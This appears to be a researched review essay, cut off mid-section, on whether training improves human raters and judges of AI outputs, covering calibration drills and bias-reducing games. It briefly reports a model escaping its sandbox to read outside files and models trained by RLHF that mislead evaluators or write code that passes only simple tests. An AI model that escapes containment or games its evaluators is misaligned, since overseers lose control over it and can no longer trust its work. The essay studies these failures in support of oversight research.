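# Can training make humans better overseers and judges of AI outputs?

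## What human overseers of AI do, and what training could change

Human overseers of artificial intelligence are the people who check what an AI system produces and correct the system when it goes wrong. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, rely on overseers while training a model, before releasing it and once it is in use. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", and they worry that this judgement is becoming the weak link. One response is to give overseers better tools, and another is to train their judgement, as intelligence agencies and airlines have tried to do with their own staff.

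### Raters, red-teamers and debate judges

A rater scores or compares AI outputs, often to produce training data. The best-known use of such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI applied to its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, so each ranking contained six to 36 pairwise comparisons.

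From these comparisons the team trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. If two answers get the scores *a* and *b*, the model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. In the last step GPT-3 produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Contractors labelled nothing at this stage, so a rater's bias towards, say, confident prose reaches the finished model through the reward model, which applies it to far more answers than the rater saw.

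Developers ask raters for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. But raters are no longer the only source of feedback. In Constitutional AI, one of the alternatives that *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reviews, a model criticises and revises its own outputs against a list of written principles. This reduces human labelling and makes the result depend on the quality of the principles. People still do much of the work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

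In adversarial testing, red-teamers deliberately search for inputs that make a system behave badly. They report failures to the developer, who can then add training examples, build a filter or delay release. Developers can use reports from other outside testers in much the same way. One partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it, and says that it considers external evaluators' input when deciding whether to launch.

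*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a debate scheme in which two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and a human judge decides which is telling the truth. Developers train the debaters only to win. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. The debater for Alaska objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the debater for Bali replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh both points without having thought of either. The hope is that a liar facing a capable opponent eventually runs out of replies, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy.

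### Why the checking gets harder

All of this is simple enough while the overseer knows more than the model. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a harder case, in which a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods, such as debate, are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not check unaided, mostly by reducing a hard judgement to easier ones.

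RLHF can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes a question. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes a program and could run their own tests. After RLHF, the evaluators approved outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards.

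Some of the programming result follows from the study's design. Wen and colleagues rewarded that model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, and the model learned to produce faulty programs that passed simple tests. The models were also very small by present standards and the evaluators were short of time, so the exact figures are unlikely to apply widely. The mechanism seems more likely to, because training a model on approval rewards any error its raters cannot see.

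*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to AI agents that carry out safety research. It argues that such training removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. Some will also be mistakes no human colleague would make. For example, an agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour as "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Some of the agents' arguments may be too difficult for any human to understand. Much of this is inferred from how training works and supported by examples from current models, and it concerns systems more capable than those Wen and colleagues studied.

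In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a trial of AI systems on research problems in mathematics, at least two specialists refereed each solution. They repeatedly found routine steps worked out in meticulous detail and the hardest steps glossed over, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" and sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the result. Anyone who spot-checked a few lines of such a proof would mostly see the careful ones.

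AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It concludes that existing techniques largely work for today's models but depend on conditions that are likely to erode, such as models reasoning in text that people can read. Training may still help overseers, but it will have to be updated as those conditions change.

### The superjudge proposal

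When Irving and Askell wrote, no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so they proposed that psychologists and other social scientists run experiments with people as both debaters and judges. They took their example from superforecasters, amateurs whom Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found to predict world events better than most peers and many professionals. They hoped that, in the best case, researchers could "find, train, or assemble" superjudges, people who judge well enough that an AI system trained to convince them would end up telling the truth. They thought the judge's ability mattered greatly because they expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and flaws alike.

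Three of the questions they put to social scientists bear directly on training.

Irving and Askell suggested identifying good judges by comparing each judge's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people with more time to think. Ideally this method would work without known answers, since debate is meant to settle questions that have none. But experimenters need known answers to test the method, so Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not.

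For Irving and Askell, how much to trust debate depends on whether a judge's skill transfers between subjects. If it doesn't extend beyond the domain where it was measured, there is little reason to rely on it for the new arguments of a more capable AI. They had some hope that skill at evaluating arguments might transfer even where expert knowledge does not. Evidence from other professions is a reason for caution. Meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers all judge odds well in their own fields, and *How generalizable is good judgment?*, a study of judgement across several tasks, links good expert prediction to regular, clear feedback and repeated chances to learn. Overseers of advanced AI often get neither; for example, a rater who approves a subtly wrong proof may never learn of the mistake.

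Irving and Askell list several methods that might help people judge better, including practice, peer review, argument mapping (drawing an argument's structure as a diagram) and debiasing (training and other measures meant to reduce a systematic error of judgement). They also set a demanding standard, which is that judges should be tested against debaters at their best. Seeing through a clumsy liar shows little about a judge's ability to oversee an AI debater, which will have practised.

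*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people who judge with the help of a mostly reliable AI system, proposes using superjudges differently, by studying how the most successful judges work and then training models to imitate them. If that succeeded, having a handful of very good judges might matter more than modestly improving thousands of ordinary ones.

### What it means to judge better

Being a "better" overseer involves at least two abilities, calibration and discrimination, and a person can have one without the other. A rater is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the answers they call 80% likely to be correct are correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, even if the probabilities the rater states are inaccurate.

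The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. One rater puts 80% on every answer. That is perfect calibration with no discrimination, and the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A second rater puts 60% on every right answer and 40% on every wrong one. The gap is 0.4 each time, so the score is again 0.16, but this rater has separated right from wrong answers perfectly and is only underconfident. Relabelling the second rater's 60s as 100s and 40s as zeros would make every rating correct, but no relabelling could separate the first rater's right answers from the wrong ones, because they all have the same rating.

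Calibration is still useful. AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving less weight to judgements that raters are unsure of, and to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. But calibration does not itself find errors. When Shi and colleagues rescaled AI models' confidence scores to match their accuracy more closely, the new scores did not necessarily distinguish wrong answers from right ones any better.

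Most overseers do not state probabilities anyway. They accept or reject, and for them the useful figures are the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that an overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that an overseer wrongly rejects. (Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts. Their rise from 41% to 65% is a fall in catch rate from 59% to 35%.) Take the same 100 answers and three raters:

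| Rater | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Trained | 12 | 12 | 80% | 60% | 15% | about 1.3 |
| Merely suspicious | 12 | 48 | 44% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The first two raters are equally accurate. The trained rater makes 20 mistakes, accepting eight wrong answers and rejecting 12 right ones, and the rater who read nothing also makes 20. But about 11% of the answers the trained rater accepts are wrong, compared with 20% for the other rater. Accuracy reveals less when errors are rarer. AISI expects people who audit AI agents to review work that is nearly all fine. If two items in a thousand are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is 99.8% accurate.

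The catch rate alone misleads in the opposite direction, because the suspicious rater and the trained one both catch 60% of errors. The suspicious rater has only become more willing to reject answers, and 20% of the answers they accept are still wrong, the same share as in a random selection.

Psychologists combine the two rates in the sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). They assume that every answer arouses some suspicion in the rater, that wrong answers arouse more on average, and that the rater rejects an answer when suspicion exceeds a personal cut-off. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The formula is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the trained rater, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.15) is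 −1.04, so d′ is about 1.3. For the suspicious rater, the two terms are identical, so d′ is zero. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates without changing d′, which increases only when the rater gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The formula can't be applied to the rater who accepts everything, because z has no finite value at zero.

Near transfer is a gain from training that carries over to similar tasks, and far transfer is one that carries over to tasks that differ in content and form. For example, a rater who practises on summaries of news stories shows near transfer if they then do better on summaries of court rulings, and far transfer if they get better at spotting sabotage in an agent's log of commands. Overseers also need the gain to hold when the AI model changes, and sometimes when the opponent changes, because a new model or debater may go wrong in ways the training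 never covered.

### Training, selection, tools and pay

Training changes what a person can do, through instruction, practice or feedback. A team of overseers can also improve through selection, which changes who does the work, even if nobody learns anything. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used both for their raters. They hired contractors who did well on a screening test, then took them through onboarding, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. The screened raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a second group hired from the same vendors without the screening. These rates give no sign that the screening helped, but they do not show that it failed either, because raters can agree and all be wrong.

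Help from an AI can raise overseers' overall accuracy while lowering it on the questions the AI gets wrong. In one arm of their study, Shi and colleagues had an AI model split each question into parts and suggest answers to the parts where its confidence was high. Panels of three people were right on 64.5% of questions with this help and 62.5% without it. On the questions the model had got wrong, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not fully explain the differences. Written critiques from an AI have a better record, at least for finding flaws in summaries and code, although they sometimes include invented problems, according to earlier work cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

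A change in procedure can also look like an improvement in the judge. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which the lay judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, on another question, they let the judge interrupt with queries, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. Two debates are very little evidence, but nobody had trained the judges between them.

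Pay affects how hard people work and also what they are willing to say. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, $4 and $2 at the next level down, and a flat $2 for "unsure". An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would average $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming moderate confidence and $2 by admitting ignorance. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as true probabilities. Payment by Brier score would remove the incentive to overstate confidence. If the true chance is p and the evaluator reports q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. Under either scheme, a bonus can change the confidence an overseer reports without changing the overseer's ability to judge.

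When working organisations train reviewers, they usually change other things that could affect performance at the same time. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) reports that human reviewers of a business's AI agent improved by 0.11 to 0.16 on a measure of how well they matched expert auditors. Over the same period, the reviewers received training, but the guidelines, the sample of audited conversations and the AI judge working alongside them also changed. According to the paper, the data cannot separate the effects of these changes. Isolating the effect of training would have required assigning it to reviewers at random and keeping the other conditions constant for everyone.

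## Calibration drills and their transfer to petroleum engineering

Calibration is one of the easier parts of judgement to train. In a typical drill, people respond to questions with known answers, state how sure they are each time, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Psychologists have run drills like this since the 1950s, and the drills usually improve calibration on the kind of question people practised. Overseers of AI will spend little of their time on quiz questions, so a drill will help them much only if the improvement carries over to other material.

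### Most of the learning comes at once

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested people in 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants. People chose one of two answers and stated the probability that it was right. After each session, an experimenter gave them a graph of their calibration and several scores, and discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. Almost all the learning followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three training sessions showed the same pattern.

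The two experiments had only 24 trainees. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that for 12 of them, overconfidence (average stated probability minus the share of correct answers) fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0. What people learn in one session is probably simple, and Koriat and colleagues suggest that the trainees mostly learned to adjust the numbers they reported. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training, so a developer might find some well-calibrated raters just by testing applicants.

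The gain from calibration training carried over only a little to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. According to Koriat and colleagues, the gain did not carry over to tasks with the same answer format but different content. If trainees had only needed to learn to express doubt as a number, the change of content should not have mattered.

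The gain may have lasted, though. A follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), tested 15 of the former trainees, three months to a year after their training, and 12 untrained people on 500 questions. The untrained people were right 85% of the time when they claimed to be certain. The trainees claimed certainty less than half as often and were right 96% of the time when they did.

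But the trainees were no better at noticing which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had sorted the questions by an objective measure. For example, a question about which of two cities is bigger counted as easy if one was several times the size of the other. Participants overall got about 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones, so their average confidence should have been about 24 points higher on the easy set. It rose by only 37% of that amount among untrained people and 30% among trainees, a difference small enough to be chance. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trainees may have been lucky, because the test happened to be about as hard as the questions they had trained on. On a much easier test, the same habits would have made them underconfident.

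Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested eight people who worked on calibration research, themselves included. These experts knew about overconfidence and overcorrected for it, so their average confidence was 6.8 points below their accuracy. They adjusted their confidence to difficulty better than the other two groups did, by 60% of the ideal amount. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff both beat the experts' average on this measure but wrote that they didn't know how, which makes the skill hard to teach.

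### The petroleum questions

Oil companies would benefit if calibration training transferred between subjects, because their engineers and geologists routinely estimate ranges for uncertain quantities, people tend to make such ranges too narrow, and writing a separate drill for every speciality is laborious. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested whether one general-knowledge drill could be used instead. The 54 participants were students and recent graduates of the petroleum school at the University of Adelaide. For each question, they gave a low and a high figure, aiming to be 80% confident that the truth lay between them. One general-knowledge question asked how many countries the Nile crosses. A petroleum question asked how many times greater the Young's modulus (a measure of stiffness) is for a stiff sandstone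 than for coal.

Everyone first took a test of 30 general-knowledge questions, and the researchers formed two groups with similar scores. They emailed one group a document that explained overconfidence, plotted each person's ranges against the true answers, showed how they compared with other participants and advised them on how to improve, chiefly by giving wider ranges. The other group received nothing. Both groups then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum.

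Before the feedback, 42% of the trained group's ranges contained the true answer, against a target of 80%. Afterwards, about 60% did on general knowledge questions, a large gain for one emailed document but still well short of the target. On the petroleum questions, about 50% did, no better than in the untrained group.

Comparing the trained group with its own earlier result is more encouraging. Its 50% on petroleum was significantly higher than its 42% on the first test, which would mean that nearly half of the improvement transferred. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that transfer, if it happened, was incomplete. The comparison with the untrained group seems more reliable, since that group answered the same petroleum questions, but it also has problems. The researchers moved two people who failed a quiz on the feedback from the trained group to the untrained one. And 72% of the untrained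 group had already taken a course that taught calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. That imbalance may matter less than it appears to, because people who had taken the course were no better calibrated than people who hadn't.

Babadimas and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to "recognition failure", meaning that trainees did not realise the skill applied. They take the idea from research on analogies, where people who have solved one problem often fail to see that another has the same structure because its surface details differ. Here the form of the question never changed, but petroleum students may think differently about their own subject than about rivers in Africa. The researchers suggest testing the explanation by telling trainees outright to use what they have learned, but they did not run this test, so the explanation is a guess. A reminder would presumably make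 people widen their ranges, but it might not help them tell which ranges needed widening.

The earlier studies that Babadimas and colleagues review had similarly mixed results. Adams and Adams (1961) trained people on several different tasks and found that calibration also improved on a separate task, though less than on the trained ones. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) reported that practice on general knowledge reduced overconfidence about eyewitness memories but did not improve overall calibration or discrimination. Varied practice might help people see the structure that tasks share, so a drill for raters should probably mix several kinds of AI output.

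### What a drill changes

Suppose a judge answers 100 items with 90% confidence in each and gets 70 right. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. After a drill, the judge gives 70% confidence every time, and the score falls to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The judge is now perfectly calibrated but still cannot tell which 70 answers are right.

The Brier score splits into parts that show where the improvement came from:

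Brier score = variability + miscalibration − discrimination

Variability depends on how often the judge is right overall, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of answers given that probability that were right. It was (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 before the drill and zero after it. Discrimination measures how far those shares are from the overall share of right answers. It is zero both before and after the drill, because each time the judge gives every answer the same probability.

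To score below 0.21 without getting more answers right, the judge has to separate the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. If the judge gave 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 were right, and 50% confidence to the other 50, of which 25 were right, discrimination would be 0.04 and the score would be 0.17.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether one kind of training could improve both. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. The students knew little about art history. After 100 slides, one group saw graphs of their own calibration and received a few minutes of individual advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. A second group heard a 30-minute lecture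 on the typical features of each period and kept a handout. A third did an unrelated task. All of them then judged 100 new slides, half of them hard. On the hard slides the groups changed as follows:

| Group | Overconfidence, in points | Discrimination (higher is better) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on own calibration | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Lecture on art history | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
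| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |

Students who had seen their own calibration became less overconfident, mostly by giving probabilities between 30% and 70% and rarely using 0% or 100%, but they got no better at dating art. The lecture improved students' dating of art but didn't reduce their overconfidence. The results were weaker on the easy slides, where neither kind of training clearly beat no training on the measure it was meant to improve. On those slides, the lecture also raised overconfidence from 4.1 points to 11.2, apparently because students overestimated how much they had learned.

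The lecture is the more useful training for an overseer who accepts or rejects outputs, because it improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For someone rating code, the equivalent might be a lesson on the bugs a particular model tends to produce. Stone and Opel recommend combining both kinds of training, since teaching the subject alone can leave people overconfident.

Koriat and colleagues tested a method without feedback, in which students wrote down reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one and stating a probability. Across 68 students, overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, roughly as much as in the training study. In a second experiment, students who wrote one reason against their chosen answer became better calibrated, while those who wrote one reason in its favour did not. This is more a change of procedure than a skill, and it is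 slow, since students in the first experiment had about three minutes a question. But transfer is less of a concern if raters have to write an objection on the rating form every time.

### A commercial course and a football tournament

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and gives trainees repeated quizzes with feedback. It also teaches them to start with very wide ranges, to assume their answer is wrong and explain why, and to compare each answer with a bet. For example, someone who claims to be 80% sure chooses between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and winning $1,000 on a wheel that pays out 80% of the time, and should lower their stated confidence if they prefer the wheel.

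Before and after the course, the analysts estimated city populations, giving ranges they were 90% sure of, and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Their ranges were far too narrow at first and improved a good deal. But they started out underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more so. Their accuracy on those statements fell from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by more than four points.

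Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered analysts' confidence generally and did not make them better at monitoring their own knowledge. Consistent with this, analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The study had no untrained group, so practice or some other change between the tests could explain part of the result, though it is hard to see why practice alone would make people better calibrated on the ranges and more biased on the other task. Testing only the ranges would have made the course look clearly successful.

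Shorter training has also had some success. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took under 30 minutes, and it modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and accuracy. Because the forecasts were about real events, the result is more relevant to working judgement than a quiz result would be. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the study exploratory, and their result comes from matching similar participants after the fact, which cannot rule out unmeasured differences. Kelly and Mandel also cite a 2023 study by Doussau and colleagues as an exception to the usual finding that feedback improves calibration.

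These courses are very short compared with the years some people spend making such judgements. Bridge players, for example, bid to win a certain number of tricks and find out within minutes whether they can. Gideon Keren studied experienced players in 1987, and Kelly and Mandel cite his work as evidence that people who get timely feedback can be extremely well calibrated. This is encouraging, but the players were not randomly assigned to years of bridge, and those who judged their hands badly may have given up the game, so practice may not fully explain the result. There is also not much reason to expect the players to be well calibrated at other tasks, as Kelly and Mandel include Keren's work among studies in which calibration did not generalise easily.

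A developer could give raters some of the same conditions by mixing answers that experts had already checked into their normal work and revealing the experts' verdicts straight away. Raters would be practicing the actual task, so the training would depend less on transfer. This would be hardest to arrange for outputs that even experts cannot check.

### Weighting raters by their confidence

Calibration is directly useful when several raters judge the same output and a developer gives more weight to the more confident ones. If raters make mistakes independently, and an answer is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone looks at it, the ideal weight for a vote cast with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). A vote at 50% gets no weight, and a vote at 95% gets about three and a half times as much as one at 70%.

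Suppose one rater is 95% sure that an answer is correct and two others are each 70% sure that it is wrong. The odds that it is correct appear to be 19 × 3/7 × 3/7, or about 3.5 to 1, which is a 78% chance. But if the first rater is right only 75% of the time when claiming to be 95% sure, the 19 should be a 3. The chance then falls to 36%, and the combined verdict changes from correct to wrong.

So calibration training can improve verdicts if it corrects differences between raters. If a drill shrank everyone's weights by the same proportion, the side that was ahead would stay ahead and no verdict would change. The drill would still give the developer a more accurate idea of how certain each verdict was, which would help in deciding what to send to a second reviewer. If all the raters said 70% about everything, like the judge with the score of 0.21, weighting would amount to a simple majority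 vote.

Developers may not need to train raters to be well calibrated. With enough checked answers, they can work out how often a given rater is right when claiming 95% confidence and use that figure in place of the 95%.

Either kind of correction can go out of date. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees barely adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions, and raters may do the same when a new model makes subtler mistakes. If so, their accuracy would drop much more than their confidence, and weights based on the old model's outputs would give those raters too much influence. None of these drills used AI outputs, so the size of the error is unknown. Checking a fresh sample whenever the model or the task changes would reveal it.

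The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. If the same fluent but faulty paragraph persuades three raters, the formula counts one mistake three times. If each rater says 80%, the formula gives combined odds of 64 to 1, or more than 98%. That figure would be far too high even if each rater were perfectly calibrated.

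## Debiasing games built for intelligence analysts

When raters make the same mistakes because they share a bias, debiasing training may help by weakening that bias. US intelligence agencies have a similar problem with their analysts. In 2011, the agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), asked for computer games that would train people to be less biased.

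In 2005 a presidential commission examined why intelligence analysts had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It found that they accepted information that fitted the prevailing theory and tended to discount information that contradicted it. IARPA, quoted in Discover magazine, warned that analysts who rely on mental shortcuts may adopt beliefs that are "logically unsound or not supported by evidence".

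IARPA's Sirius programme aimed to train players to recognise and mitigate the biases that commonly affect intelligence analysis, and to measure how well they did so, according to the agency's page *Sirius*. *SIRIUS Overview*, by programme manager Rita Bush, also lists independent validation among the objectives, and an outside team later compared the competing games.

### Teaching a bias by provoking it

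The games covered six biases:

- Confirmation bias is gathering and interpreting evidence in a way that supports what one already believes.
- The fundamental attribution error is explaining someone's behaviour by their character when the situation explains it better.
- Bias blind spot is thinking oneself less biased than one's peers.
- Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first number or fact one considers.
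- Representativeness, as a bias, is judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, while neglecting things like how common it is.
- Social projection is assuming that other people share one's own feelings, thoughts and values.

*Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes* deals with the first three. The player searches for a neighbour who has disappeared amid a fraud at the drug company where she works. The player makes decisions on limited evidence, and eight of these invite confirmation bias. Each of the three levels ends with a review, in which experts define the biases and describe professionals who showed them, including the Iraq analysts. The player then sees how biased their own decisions were and how they could have avoided the bias, and works through practice problems with immediate feedback.

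The lessons on confirmation bias use three kinds of problem. The first is a logic puzzle in which players test a rule of the form "if P, then Q". They learn to look for a case of P without Q, which would disprove the rule, instead of collecting cases that fit it. In the second, players test a possible cause, such as whether honey was the reason a cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour turned out well. The right test is to bake the cake again with sugar instead of honey, keeping the margarine and brown flour. In the third, players who suspect that someone is an extravert learn to ask questions that would reveal an introvert.

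A second game, *Missing: The Final Secret*, covers the other three biases in the same way. At one point the player judges which of two species of fish is more common in a lake, using a small catch and a large one. Players who give biased answers in the practice rounds get more questions, up to 16 in total.

In 1982, Baruch Fischhoff, who had helped run the 1980 calibration experiments, described four ways to debias people: warn them about a bias, tell them which way it pushes their judgement, give them feedback, and coach them at length. The games use all four. IARPA also commissioned two half-hour videos, which define the biases, act them out and suggest remedies, but cannot give viewers feedback.

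### Games against videos

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared the two *Missing* games with the videos. The participants were people in Pittsburgh, mostly with some college education, who were randomly assigned to play a game once or watch a video once. They were given a test of bias before the training, another right after it, and a third online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. The laboratory session was completed by 243 people in the first experiment and 238 in the second, and about 80% of them also completed the online test.

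Immediately after training, the game reduced overall bias by 46% in the first experiment and 32% in the second, while the videos reduced it by 19% and 26%. At the later tests, the reductions were 35% and 24% for the game and 20% and 19% for the videos. The results for each bias appear below as effect sizes, which express the average reduction in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

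| Bias | Game: straight after → later | Video: straight after → later |
|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 → 0.58 | 0.38 → 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 → 0.72 | 0.38 → 0.52 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.66 |
| Social projection | 1.11 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 → 1.05 | 1.80 → 1.09 |

These are large effects for about an hour of training. The game most clearly outperformed the video in the first experiment and on social projection, while the video did as well as the game on anchoring.

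Video viewers learned more about the biases than game players did, at least at first. In the first experiment, viewers' average score on a test of recognising and telling apart the biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while players' rose from 36 to 59. Yet the viewers later showed more bias than the players. A rater who can define confirmation bias may still show it, so a quiz on definitions would be a poor way to check whether a course had worked.

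Morewedge and colleagues describe the effects as "domain-general", meaning that bias fell on problems set in different contexts and on kinds of problem the game had not taught. The game taught three of the six kinds of problem in their test of confirmation bias. The untaught kinds included judging whether two things were related. The effect on the untaught problems was 0.79 immediately after the game and 0.65 eight weeks later, compared with 0.78 and 0.24 on the taught problems.

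Surprisingly, the gain lasted better on problems the game had not taught. Differences in starting scores may be part of the reason, since the gap between the two sets of problems disappeared at the later test once the researchers adjusted for them. Practice at taking the tests may also have helped, but the experiments had no untrained group to show how much. Either way, this is near transfer, because all of the problems came from questionnaires designed to measure bias, and people answered them in the same study in which they were trained.

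*Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020) later repeated the second comparison and added an untrained group. People in Boston were randomly assigned to play the game, watch the video, watch another person's game live on a second screen, or take a five-minute break. Of these, 277 completed the study. The break group improved a little, with an effect size of 0.38, presumably through practice. The effect was 1.52 for the video, 1.86 for watching someone play and 2.00 for playing, so practice explains only a small part of the immediate gain. The researchers did not test people again later, and all three had worked on the 2015 experiments.

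Watching someone play a game worked about as well as playing it, and how biased the player was didn't seem to matter. A company training raters might therefore get much of the benefit by having them watch an experienced colleague's mistakes and corrections, though Yoon and colleagues did not test that.

Other teams' games had less consistent results. *Implicit and Explicit Training in the Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Dunbar, Miller and colleagues, 2014) tested a game called MACBETH on 703 people. The game worked better than a video when it taught the biases explicitly and people played it more than once. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021), a systematic review, describes a 2018 study in which neither a game nor a video reduced the bias blind spot, although an earlier study had found that both did.

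*Teaching Decision Making With Serious Games* (Rhodes, Kopecky and colleagues, 2017), the outside team's comparison, is more useful than any one developer's test. According to Korteling and colleagues, the team first compared five games with a video on the same biases and with an unrelated video. Eight weeks later, four of the games did better than the video on the biases. The team then retested the three games with the best results immediately after training, and this time none did better than that video after 12 weeks. It seems fairly well established that this sort of training reduces bias on questionnaires for two or three months, but the case for paying for a game instead of a half-hour video is weaker.

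### The racing case

Overseers will not usually get a questionnaire that hints at which bias to avoid. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training affected a decision that people did not know was related to it. They offered the first *Missing* game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, as a free way to improve their managerial decisions. Of 318 students, 316 signed up and chose their sessions from those available over 20 days.

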